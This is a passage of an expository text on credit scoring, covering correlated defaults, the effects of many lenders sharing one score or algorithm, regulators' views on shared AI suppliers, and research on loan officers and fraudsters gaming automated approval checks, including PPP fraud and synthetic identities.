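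Coval and colleagues point out that mortgage pools often contained loans from the same areas and the same years, which made their defaults more likely to coincide. Defaults were also more common than expected, and lenders recovered less from each one. Of 30 top-rated tranches of repackaged securities that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 later fell to junk ratings. Investors' losses can't be used to measure how much of the problem was correlation, because the higher default rates and lower recoveries hurt investors at the same time.

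### Local banks and national lenders

A small bank that makes all its loans in one area can fail because of a single factory closure or local housing bust, even if its loan officers know every borrower. A national lender can avoid much of this risk. Heinen and colleagues cite Kau, Keenan and Li, who found that mortgages from the same metropolitan area were more correlated than mortgages from different ones.

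Suppose that r is 0.15 for two borrowers in the same region and 0.05 for two in different regions, and that each borrower has a 2 percent chance of default. In a year so bad that it occurs once a century, the default rate would be 10.6 percent at a bank that lends in only one region and about 5.8 percent at a bank that spreads its loans thinly over many regions.

Varotto and Ventura report that during the housing crisis, default rates roughly doubled in most states but rose about sixfold in California, Nevada, Florida and Arizona. If the rate had been 1 percent everywhere beforehand, a lender with loans only in Nevada would have reached 6 percent. One with a fifth of its loans in those four states and the rest elsewhere would have reached 2.8 percent. But no mix of states would have avoided the doubling. Spreading loans across states makes any one lender less likely to fail because of defaults,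 but it doesn't reduce the number of defaults in the country.

Scoring probably helped lenders diversify, since banks that used it lent to small firms much farther away. But a mistake in a national model affects every region. If the national lender in the example underestimates its borrowers' risk by half, its default rate in the bad year rises from 5.8 to 10.3 percent, almost the same as the local bank's. Local bankers can make equally large mistakes, but one banker's mistake affects only one region unless others make it too.

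National lenders can diversify but don't necessarily do so. The Basel formula gives them little reason to, because the capital required for a loan doesn't depend on the bank's other loans. The Basel Committee wanted rules simple enough for many banks to apply, so it assumed a well-diversified bank and left concentration to supervisors. Varotto and Ventura found that four of the largest American banks charged slightly less for mortgages with a higher estimated r, other things equal, while several smaller lenders charged more. They suggest that Basel's flat r of 0.15 may have encouraged the large banks' pricing. Another possible reason is that large mortgages had the highest estimates of r and cost less to process per dollar lent.

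### No direct comparison

None of these studies compares default correlation before and after lenders adopted scoring. Varotto and Ventura's data begin in 1999, several years after mortgage lenders started using bureau scores. In *Credit scoring e organizzazione dell'attività di prestito delle banche*, an Italian survey of the literature, Buzzacchi, Pagnini and Valsecchi (2014) noted that most research looked at how a single bank organizes its lending, and concluded that nobody had yet fully assessed the effect of credit scoring on the whole system. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a shared model can make losses occur together, but not that scoring made defaults more correlated than they had been under loan officers.

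A before-and-after study would be difficult because each year provides only one observation of the state of the economy, however many loans a researcher has. The comparison would need several bad years both before and after lenders adopted the models. Mortgage scoring also spread while securitization and lending standards were changing, which would make its effect hard to isolate.

Prediction errors might be easier to study than defaults. If shared models spread mistakes, the gap between predicted and actual defaults should have become more similar in regions that used the same model, even if their local economies had little in common.

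## What happens when many lenders use the same score

Lenders that buy the same credit score tend to make the same mistakes about the same people. In the variance formula for error correlation, this is only a disadvantage, because shared errors don't average out. The formula doesn't include the fact that many applicants try another lender after a refusal, so it also matters whether the next lender repeats the previous one's judgment.

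### Why shared errors can protect lenders

When banks judge applicants independently, a bad borrower can keep applying until one bank mistakenly approves the loan. Economists call this a winner's curse because the bank that wins the loan is the one that misjudged the borrower. Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, calculated that a shared filter, such as a commercial credit score, could spare banks these losses even if it were less accurate than each bank's own judgment.

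Suppose each bank independently approves a good borrower with probability p and refuses a bad one with probability s. All n banks refuse a good borrower with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and a bad one with probability sⁿ. The share of good borrowers who get a loan somewhere is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the share of bad borrowers who do is 1 − sⁿ.

Now suppose all the banks use one filter that is right with probability b about either kind of borrower. Applying again just produces the same answer, so b of the good borrowers and 1 − b of the bad ones get loans, however many banks there are. The loss rate depends on the ratio of good loans to bad ones, so the two arrangements have the same loss rate when

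b / (1 − b) = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / [1 − sⁿ]

If 20 banks are each 90 percent accurate, almost every good borrower gets a loan. About 88 percent of bad borrowers also get one, because the chance that all 20 banks reject a bad borrower is only about 12 percent (0.9²⁰). The right-hand side is then about 1.14, so b is about 53 percent.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 are good.

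| Independent banks, each 90% accurate | Good borrowers with loans | Bad borrowers with loans | Bad borrowers' share of loans | Accuracy at which a shared filter has the same loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 20 | 2.7% | 90% |
| 2 | 792 | 38 | 4.6% | 84% |
| 5 | 800 | 82 | 9.3% | 71% |
| 10 | 800 | 130 | 14.0% | 61% |
| 20 | 800 | 176 | 18.0% | 53% |

The 53 percent filter, which is barely better than a coin toss, is still not as good as 20 careful banks. It would turn away about 374 of the 800 good borrowers, while the banks would turn away almost none, and the loss rate doesn't count these false rejections.

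Profits do reflect false rejections, and Shaffer gives two examples with 20 banks. In the first, 80 percent of applicants are good and repay in full, bad borrowers repay half, and the interest rate is 10 percent. On loans of $1,000, a bank earns $100 from a good borrower and loses $450 on a bad one. For the 1,000 applicants in the table, the 20 banks would earn $80,000 on good loans and lose about $79,000 on bad ones, for a profit of about $1,000. A shared filter would produce the same profit if it were 53.5 percent accurate, and $63,000 if it were 90 percent accurate.

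In the other example, 90 percent of applicants are good, and bad borrowers repay 80 percent, so a bad loan loses only $120. The 20 independent banks earn about $79,500, so banks would prefer their own judgment to a shared filter that was less than 89.7 percent accurate. Turning away a good borrower costs almost as much here as lending to a bad one, and lending to everybody would earn $78,000. Shaffer infers that banks should value a shared filter more in recessions, when defaults are more common.

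These results assume that banks cannot see earlier refusals. With 90 percent accuracy, each refusal cuts the ratio of good to bad borrowers by a factor of nine. In the first example, the ratio starts at 4 to 1, then falls to 4 to 9 after one refusal and 4 to 81 after two. An applicant who has been refused twice and then passes a third bank's filter has only a 31 percent chance of being good. If the third bank knew about the refusals, it could turn such applicants away, and much of the winner's curse would disappear.

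The model also assumes that people apply to every bank if necessary, and that the banks' errors are completely independent. Shaffer notes that real applicants give up after a few refusals, and that banks working from the same financial records can't form entirely separate opinions. Both facts would make the problem smaller. The shared filter's advantage requires all the banks to adopt it, because a bank that switched alone would still be giving its rivals' rejected applicants another chance.

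Shaffer found some signs of the winner's curse in bank records from 1986 to 1995. A new bank should attract people whom every existing bank has refused, and American banks in their third to sixth years did write off loans at about twice the rate of mature banks. Inexperience could also explain this, though Shaffer thinks that unlikely because regulators require new banks to have experienced managers.

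Among nearly 3,000 established banks in 1990, those in cities with more banks wrote off more loans. Going from five banks to six was associated with a rise of 0.027 percentage points in the write-off rate, which averaged about 1 percent. Tougher competition may have loosened lending standards in those cities, so this is only weak support for the theory.

The relationship was clear for business loans but not for consumer loans, where banks already shared credit bureau data. This difference is weak evidence that shared information helps, because the estimate for consumer loans was larger than the one for business loans, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

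### When a more accurate model lowers the total

Shaffer's banks can lend to everyone they approve. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied decision-makers who each have a limited number of places to fill. They proved that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can make decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgment it replaces. Their main example is hiring, but the logic can be shown with loans.

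Suppose, with invented numbers, that two lenders can each fund one loan, and three people apply. A loan to applicant A would earn $10,000, while loans to the other two would break even. The lenders choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each lender's staff rank A first 80 percent of the time and last otherwise, and the two staffs err independently. A model that both lenders can buy ranks A first 90 percent of the time and last otherwise.

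The table shows what a lender can expect to earn.

| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lender uses its staff | $4,800 | $4,400 |
| Lender uses the model | $5,400 | $4,500 |

A lender earns more by using the model whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then earns $4,500 instead of the $4,800 it would have earned if both had kept their staff. Applicant A misses out whenever the model is wrong, which is 10 percent of the time, up from 4 percent when both lenders' staff had to be wrong.

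In this example, the problem arises only if the model is between about 89 and 96 percent accurate. Below that range, a lender whose rival uses the model would do better to keep its staff. Above it, the model is accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion. The problem also depends on the kind of error. If a mistaken ranking put A second instead of last, the lender choosing second would pick A, and the lenders would lose nothing by sharing the model.

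Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers two firms and requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in each must be better on average than its second choice. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the firm ahead of it is less accurate. Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that both firms will choose, even though it leaves both worse off than if each had used its own ranking.

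The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that, if one firm uses it, the other earns the same whether it uses the algorithm or its own staff. So when both firms use the algorithm, each earns what it would earn by using staff against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, a firm using staff would earn more if its rival also used staff, because the rival would be less accurate. Both firms would therefore earn more if both used staff. If the algorithm is made slightly more accurate, each firm has a definite reason to adopt it, but both still earn less than they would if both used staff.

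Sharing an algorithm does little harm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples. In one case with three candidates, it lowered the total value of the two hires by about 4 percent. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing a ranking can do more harm when some choices lose money, as bad loans do, and can even turn an overall gain into a loss. But under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Under another, a firm can do better by copying its rival than by using an equally accurate ranking of its own.

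Shaffer's result and this one both come from the extra chances that independent judgments give each applicant, although they seem to conflict. In Shaffer's first example, most of the additional loans go to bad borrowers. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the number of places is fixed, so any bad choice that results from another opinion must displace another choice.

A model by Peng and Garg, described in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), shows how much this difference matters. Its employers have a fixed number of jobs, so they set higher cut-offs when they judge candidates independently than when they share an algorithm. With independent judgments, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100 percent as the number of employers grows, as long as very large errors are rare enough. Shaffer's banks, by contrast, keep the same filter however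 many rivals they have. Real banks could raise their cut-offs as their applicants got worse, which would avoid some of the losses but cause more false rejections.

### Being refused everywhere

When lenders make errors independently, a good borrower rejected by one may still get a loan from another. Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision by an algorithm is not a moral problem in most circumstances, but becomes one when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, and so exclude a person from a broad range of opportunities. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) describe such an algorithm as a bottleneck. They say its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects, and on whether an unfavorable result rules a person out or only counts against them.

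Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose measuring the problem by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good borrowers, unrelated errors would lead both to refuse the same 1 percent. If both actually refuse the same 5 percent, the ratio is 5.

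They tested whether shared training data raises this ratio, using records of 1,000 German loans, among other data. They trained pairs of models either on the same records or on separate samples from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, but the models trained on the same records generally, though not always, failed the same people more often. Tests with larger shared models gave mixed results. The German experiment also differs from two lenders judging one applicant, because one model predicted whether a loan was good or bad and the other predicted whether it was larger than a set amount.

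Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing an algorithm need not exclude more people. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Even with a shared algorithm, an applicant rejected by one employer may be the next employer's top choice among those who remain. Independent algorithms can also leave out a strong candidate whom every employer ranks second, if each employer has a different first choice. Bommasani and colleagues also accept that some people must miss out everywhere when there are more applicants than places.

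Hedden and Raghavan's reply assumes a fixed number of places. They acknowledge that if employers hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would get jobs under independent algorithms, but they object that this just assumes more jobs. They extend their argument to lending on the grounds that, "to a first approximation," lenders have a certain amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

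The approximation that lenders make a fixed number of loans is doubtful in many cases. A lender that sells its mortgages can keep lending as long as it finds buyers, so its own funds don't set a firm limit. Scoring also changed how many loans banks made, at least in the short run. The African bank rejected more applicants after it introduced a score, while large American banks that adopted scoring lent more to small firms.

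Shaffer's first example has 800 good and 200 bad applicants. If all the banks lend to anyone who passes a shared filter that is 90 percent accurate, they make 740 loans, 20 of them to bad borrowers, and 80 good borrowers can't get a loan anywhere. If 20 banks screen applicants independently, almost every good borrower gets a loan, but so do 176 bad ones. If the banks have only enough money for 740 loans, however, 260 applicants go without either way, and sharing the filter affects only which ones.

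Real lending lies somewhere between these cases. If lenders using the same score turn away many applicants, they may have unused money and lower their cut-offs or interest rates to attract borrowers. Bubb and Kaufman found a rise in the number of American mortgages at a credit score of 620, which they attributed to common underwriting guidelines. This rise suggests that many people just below a widely used cut-off did not get a loan elsewhere. But it doesn't show that the total number of loans fell, since lenders may have made more loans to people above the cut-off.

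Lenders can also use the same score with different cut-offs. Shaffer expects borrowers to learn which banks are lenient, and those with low scores to go to banks that accept more risk and charge higher rates. Someone whose score is wrongly low might then get a loan but pay too much for it, whichever bank they choose. People below the lowest cut-off would still get no loan.

A new lender could also profit from good borrowers whom everyone else refuses. Suppose that, in Shaffer's first example, it considers only the 80 good and 180 bad borrowers whom the shared filter rejected. If its own judgment is also 90 percent accurate and independent of the filter, it would approve 72 good borrowers and 18 bad ones. Before operating costs, it would lose $900 on these loans at 10 percent interest but break even at about 11.1 percent. Competition could therefore undo much of the exclusion, but only if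 some lender can afford to investigate people whom the shared score rejects.

### Losing evidence about rejected borrowers

A lender gets some evidence about the people it turned away if they borrow elsewhere. If every lender turns away the same people, nobody gets that evidence, and lenders can't correct the score's mistakes about them.

Hedden and Raghavan consider a similar problem perhaps the most compelling objection to shared algorithms. In their simulation, 1,000 people choose one after another between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people may stop choosing it and never discover their mistake. When Hedden and Raghavan split the people into groups that could not see one another's results, the combined evidence favored the better option more often. They proved that this holds whenever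 the process runs for long enough.

Hedden and Raghavan expect the problem to be milder in hiring and lending. Two firms can't both hire the top candidate, so some must try people further down the list. For lending, their reasoning again assumes that lenders have money they are determined to lend. Even in their simulation of hiring, separate algorithms did better than one equally accurate shared algorithm. They point out that a shared algorithm could deliberately experiment, but the lender that makes the experimental loans bears the losses while all the others benefit from the results.

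### Combining many judgments into one

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm could combine many separate ones into an ensemble, for instance by averaging their scores. In principle, a single shared system can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, because it could always copy the decisions they would have produced.

A hiring simulation used 1,000 job candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. Each employer's estimate of a candidate had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ensemble, which averages the employers' estimates, chose the best candidates on average. Separate algorithms came a close second, and a single ordinary algorithm came last. With ten employers, averaging cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to about 0.16. Employers who act separately have the same information between them, but each decision uses only a small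 part of it.

An ensemble would also solve Shaffer's problem. If the 20 banks pooled their independent judgments and went with the majority, they would be wrong about fewer than one applicant in 100,000, and nobody could gain by applying again.

The benefit of averaging depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the ten employers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would reduce the standard deviation only to about 0.37. Lenders that build their models from the same credit bureau files probably make many of the same errors, so averaging those models would add little. Hedden and Raghavan also use this point to defend shared algorithms. People and separate algorithms make correlated errors too, so relying on them instead is less attractive than it looks in theory.

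The other difficulty is collecting the information. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that an ensemble might have to repeat the work of every decision-maker it replaced, and that including individual hiring managers' judgments would mean asking each manager, which could defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. Lending has an even more basic obstacle, because the officers whose opinions are most worth adding know things that aren't in the files, and this soft information is hard to pass on, even as a rating.

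Pooling data is easier than pooling opinions, but it doesn't always improve a model. *A Novel Credit Model Risk Measure* (Yoshida, de Genaro and colleagues, 2023) compared models each fitted to one bank's small-business loans in São Paulo with a model fitted to all the banks' loans. The single-bank models generally scored better on the paper's measure of the risk of using an unsuitable model. Banks have different kinds of borrowers, and a pooled model can blur those differences. But the paper tested the models on the same loans used to fit them, which favors a model tailored to one bank. The pooled model might do better on new loans, especially for a bank with few records.

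### What regulators have found

Regulators have begun to worry about banks' dependence on the same AI models and suppliers, but they have little data on whether this dependence makes lending decisions more alike. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across countries, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that many authorities asked firms whether they used AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked about the risks of firms using common data and models or following one another. The FSB described monitoring as still at an early stage.

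The FSB then proposed guidance in June 2026. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) describes it as a call for financial institutions to build safeguards against AI-related risks. RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* says the guidance contains 12 recommended practices. The last two cover cyberattacks, technology failures and outside suppliers.

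In August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about the risks of the most advanced AI models (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern' to global financial system, watchdog warns*, reports that Bailey urged firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once through "shared technology dependencies." He was referring to cyberattacks rather than errors in credit models.

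In November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026). EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that banks increasingly use AI for credit scoring, among other tasks, and that relying on the same technology can expose them to shared risks even when they use it for different purposes. The research also called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical suppliers. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly lists "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among the things that increase operational risk.

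Two banks that use the same flawed credit score could both keep lending normally for years before defaults revealed the mistake. If they only rented computers from the same company, they could still run quite different credit models on them. An outage at that company would stop both models, but everyone would notice it immediately.

Regulators could measure this second risk directly by running one set of past applications through several banks' models and counting the people whom every model would refuse. Comparing that count with the number expected if the banks' decisions were unrelated, as Bommasani and colleagues do, would show how much the models overlap. Regulators could learn how many of those refusals were mistakes only if some lender had made the loans.

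## How staff and fraudsters learned to pass automated checks

A fixed rule can fail even when everyone is honest, but dishonest people can also exploit it. A loan officer who wants a sale, or a borrower using a false name, can learn which figures get an application approved and then supply them.

### A bank where only the score could approve a loan

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a large European bank that made consumer loans on hard information alone. From May 2008 to June 2010, its 5,634 loan officers entered 242,011 applications, of which 116,969 became loans. Officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the figures they had entered and ask for a new rating. They did this so often that applications averaged 1.83 scoring attempts each, or 442,255 in total, and one was scored 69 times.

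The bank's ratings ran from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and combined five scores. One came from a credit bureau, one from personal traits such as age, and two from the customer's history with the bank. The fifth, the financial score, depended on income, costs, assets and debts. Until the end of 2008, the software rejected any application with a rating worse than 14. On January 1, 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off to 11 because it was worried about the European economy.

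Officers earned a salary plus a bonus of up to 25 percent, which depended on how much they lent and on what terms. Later defaults did not reduce the bonus. The fee for an approved loan was about 20 times the extra reward for improving a borrower's rating by one step, so officers gained by far the most from an improvement that moved an application past the cut-off. Managers also ranked officers at least once a week. When the bank tightened its cut-off, it did not change officers' sales targets.

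The table shows the average number of attempts by the first rating an application received.

| First rating | Attempts with cut-off at 14 | Attempts with cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

The number of attempts jumped between ratings of 14 and 15 under the old rule, and between 11 and 12 under the new one. The only change for borrowers with a rating of 12 was that they now failed.

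Honest officers also have more reason to recheck the figures after a rejection, so repeated attempts do not prove that officers cheated. Even applications with a first rating of 24, which had almost no chance of passing, averaged about 2.5 attempts. The score changes are more suspicious. Among applications that failed at first, the financial score rose clearly between the first and last attempts, while the other four scores, which are harder for an officer to influence, barely changed. By the study's figures, about 35,000 applications failed on the first attempt, and roughly 5,600 of them had passed by the last.

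### Thirteen minutes in May 2009

On May 4, 2009, an officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan. The borrower had assets of €1,800 and monthly costs of €1,080, and the officer never changed those figures.

| Time | Debts | Monthly income | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:14 pm | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:15:00 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Passes, but officer declines |
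| 4:15:31 pm | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:16 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Officer makes the loan |

Raising the income slightly did not get the application through, so the officer cut the debts by more than half, to €10,000, and it passed. The officer then seems to have had second thoughts and entered debts of €19,000, perhaps the true figure. When the application failed again, the officer went back to €10,000 and made the loan.

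The bank's official system deleted every attempt but the last, so its records showed a borrower with €10,000 of debts who had narrowly passed. Nothing in that entry looks wrong, because the evidence was in the sequence of attempts. Someone studying the official records might have noticed an unusual number of loans rated exactly 11, but could not have told which ones to investigate.

Random checks on the paperwork might not have helped. Officers had to file documents such as a salary certificate, so an invented income could contradict the file, but an omitted debt might not. Berg and colleagues could see the earlier attempts only because one risk-management system had archived them. Most officers did not know that the system kept these records, and the bank's own risk managers had rarely used it.

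The missing history could also make the next model less accurate. If the bank refitted its ratings to the official records, some borrowers who owed €19,000 and often defaulted would appear to have owed only €10,000. The new model would then underestimate how much debt raises the risk of default.

### Whether the new figures were true

Loans that took many attempts defaulted more often than other loans with the same final rating, but only at the cut-off. If officers had mostly been correcting typing errors, there should have been no such difference. While the cut-off was 14, 12.1 percent of borrowers with a final rating of 14 defaulted within a year if the officer had made more than two attempts, compared with 7.1 percent otherwise. After the cut-off moved to 11, the rates at a rating of 11 were 10.1 and 7.8 percent. Before the move, the difference at 11 had been small enough to be chance.

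Across all loans, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts (about 1.6) was associated with 10 to 15 percent more defaults, after adjusting for the borrower, the loan and the officer. Defaults were also higher when the attempts came in quick succession, and when the officer had lowered the borrower's recorded debts or costs. Raising the recorded assets or income, which required documents, had no clear effect on defaults.

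The default rates suggest that officers did not usually cheat to help borrowers they knew were reliable, though some may have changed the figures for that reason because they could not override the software. Before 2009, borrowers with ratings of 12 to 14 and no more than two attempts defaulted 5 to 8 percent of the time. Default rates at the neighboring ratings of 9 and 10 then rose by about 40 percent, so borrowers who truly belonged at 12 to 14 would probably have defaulted 7 to 11 percent of the time in the later period. Loans that officers had pushed to 11 defaulted 10.1 percent of the time, which is within that range. These officers do not seem to have picked out the better risks, unlike officers at German savings banks, who apparently did so when they could override scores openly.

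Counting attempts probably misses some manipulation, because an officer who guessed the right change immediately needed only two attempts. Berg and colleagues suggest that experienced officers were better at guessing. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), reports that manipulation was widespread, that low-performing officers did more of it toward the end of the year, and that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. This may be partly because the rating also set the interest rate, so borrowers with falsely good ratings paid too little.

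Hard information, which is supposed to keep loan officers from putting their own interests ahead of the bank's, only changed how they did so in this case. Agarwal and Ben-David found that officers who used judgment ignored their doubts when the bank paid them by volume. Officers without discretion changed the inputs instead.

### Online lenders in the pandemic

People outside a lender can also learn to pass its checks. The largest body of evidence comes from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), the US government's support for small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. From April 2020, private lenders made about 11.5 million PPP loans worth $793 billion. The government guaranteed the loans, paid lenders a fee for each one, and forgave the loans if borrowers met its conditions.

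A lender therefore had little reason to care whether a borrower could repay. It mainly had to check that the business existed and that its payroll was what the owner claimed. The program is therefore a test of automated checking under unusually weak incentives, not of credit scoring.

In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) looked for signs of false applications in public records. They flagged a loan if the company was missing from state business registries, if several loans went to one home address, or if pay per employee was far above the local norm for the industry. They also flagged it if the number of jobs differed greatly from what the same business had reported to another relief program. That program paid $1,000 per employee for up to ten employees, so applicants had a reason to exaggerate their staff. Many borrowers claimed ten employees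 there, then listed only themselves on the PPP application.

None of these flags proves fraud, since a couple can run two real businesses from one house. But flagged loans were also more likely to have other suspicious features. In *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (2022), Griffin told Congress about 938 loans of $20,000 each in downtown Chicago, all for "miscellaneous crop farming". Among borrowers whose criminal records the researchers checked, those who had used online lenders were 3.4 times as likely to have a felony record.

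The flags covered 1.41 million Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) loans worth $64.2 billion. *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, from the McCombs School of Business, where the researchers worked, reports that 12 percent of all loans were flagged, but 23 percent of those from online lenders. Online lenders made about 30 percent of the loans, so the rate at traditional lenders must have been around 7 percent. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which ran the program, separately identified $64 billion of potentially fraudulent PPP loans.

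Online lenders started out only slightly worse than traditional ones. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2024), a follow-up by Griffin and colleagues, reports that in the median county, 6.9 percent of online lenders' loans were flagged in April 2020, compared with 6.1 percent of traditional lenders' loans. By May 2021, the share had risen to 28.7 percent for online lenders and 10.0 percent for traditional ones. Because the problem was worst at the end, haste in the first weeks of the pandemic can't explain it.

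### The lenders' defense

American Banker's *Fintechs found to be much likelier to OK suspicious PPP loans* collected replies from three of the largest online lenders. Harvest said it had systems to catch fraud. Cross River said its standards "far exceeded" what the government required, and that it had reached almost half a million businesses by not limiting itself to existing customers. Capital Plus said the researchers had counted loans it never made. It said it had eventually declined more than 20 percent of its loans that the government's website listed as approved or funded.

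*Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* counted 1.8 million questionable loans worth $76 billion in its 2021 draft. Capital Plus made a reasonable complaint about the draft in its response. Griffin and colleagues later used records from January 2022 that left out canceled loans, and their totals fell, but the gap between online and traditional lenders remained.

Others blame the program. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure?* that the guarantee removed any incentive to review risks carefully. The House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that a manager at the online lender Kabbage had told fraud staff that "the risk here is not ours – it is SBA's risk." At the height of the program, Kabbage roughly halved the teams that did most of its fraud reviews.

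The guarantee probably explains much of the fraud, but not the differences between lenders, since traditional banks had the same guarantee. Online lending alone doesn't explain those differences either, because Square and Intuit, both online lenders, had some of the lowest rates of flagged loans. Like traditional banks, they already had many customers when the program began. Knowing the customer may have mattered more than whether software or a person handled the form. Griffin and colleagues could not test this directly because the public loan records don't show who was already a customer. They did find that online lenders had higher rates of flagged loans for every type of borrower.

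A lender's share of flagged loans also depends on who applies, so a lender that attracts more fraudsters can have a higher share even if its checks are as good as other lenders'. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two lenders each block 80 percent of false applications and approve all honest ones. If the first receives 100 false applications in every 1,000 and the second receives 500, false loans will make up about 2 percent of the first lender's loans and 17 percent of the second's.

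People did much of the checking. The subcommittee reports that Blueacorn, a company founded to process PPP loans, used off-the-shelf fraud software alongside human reviewers, many of them contractors. Managers told reviewers to spend less than 30 seconds on an application. Blueacorn received over $1 billion in fees and spent $8.6 million to prevent fraud.

### How a method traveled

Fraudsters told one another what worked. *Is Fraud Contagious?* used Facebook friendships to measure social ties between zip codes. Among zip codes with the same rate of flagged loans in the program's first round, the rate later grew much faster in those with strong ties to high-fraud areas. Physical distance made no difference once Griffin and colleagues accounted for social ties.

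Places with many social ties also tend to have similar residents, who might have discovered the same opportunity separately. But the result hardly changed when the analysis adjusted for income, education, race and other traits, or when it used only ties to places more than 500 miles away. The best evidence against coincidence is that groups of loans with the same lender, industry, amount and number of employees were more common in counties with social ties to one another.

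The researchers also matched more than 17,600 members of 136 public social media groups to PPP loans. Suspicious loans were more common among members of groups that seemed to promote fraud than among members of other groups, and members tended to use the online lender their group discussed most. Social ties did not predict who borrowed from the two largest traditional banks, where few loans were flagged as suspicious.

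A weak check at one lender could do widespread damage, even though the PPP had thousands of lenders with separate procedures, because applicants could choose their lender. Online lenders could also grow very fast, whereas a careless loan officer can approve only as many bad loans as fit into a working day. Blueacorn and a similar company, Womply, handled nearly a third of all PPP loans funded in 2021.

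### Fake people and fake papers

Criminals can get past ordinary credit scoring with synthetic identities, which combine real and invented personal details to create a borrower who does not exist. If such an identity builds up a good repayment record, it can get a credit score that indicates a safe borrower. Lenders that use the same credit bureau may then all approve loans to it.

Estimates of losses from synthetic identity fraud vary widely. The Federal Reserve put them at $20 billion for American financial institutions in 2020. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* gives an industry estimate for unsecured credit alone of $1.8 billion in the same year, rising to $2.94 billion in 2025. The credit bureau TransUnion found that synthetic identities made up a record share of new American loan and card accounts in mid-2024, with potential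 losses to lenders of $3.2 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Report finds lenders increasingly targeted by fake identity scams* (2024).

Estimates of growth also disagree. The industry estimate implies that losses grew by about 10 percent a year from 2020 to 2025. A more recent Federal Reserve page cites a report that synthetic identity fraud increased eightfold worldwide in 2025. The two figures may count different things, and companies that sell fraud detection produce many of these estimates.

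One reason for the uncertainty is that a synthetic borrower who stops paying looks like an ordinary default. In *Synthetic Identity Fraud in U.S. Payments*, Riley cites data suggesting that misidentified fraud may inflate recorded credit card losses by 20 percent. A scoring model fitted to these mislabeled records will treat the features of a convincing fake as signs of a bad borrower, and real people who share those features, such as a short credit history, may get lower scores.

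AI has made false documents easier to produce. *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents* (Martin, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,018 people, in which the most commonly altered documents were bank statements, employment documents and payslips. If the one-in-five figure is even roughly right, many of the people altering documents are ordinary borrowers, not members of criminal rings. But the survey doesn't measure how many loans lenders made because of false documents, or how many of those loans went bad.

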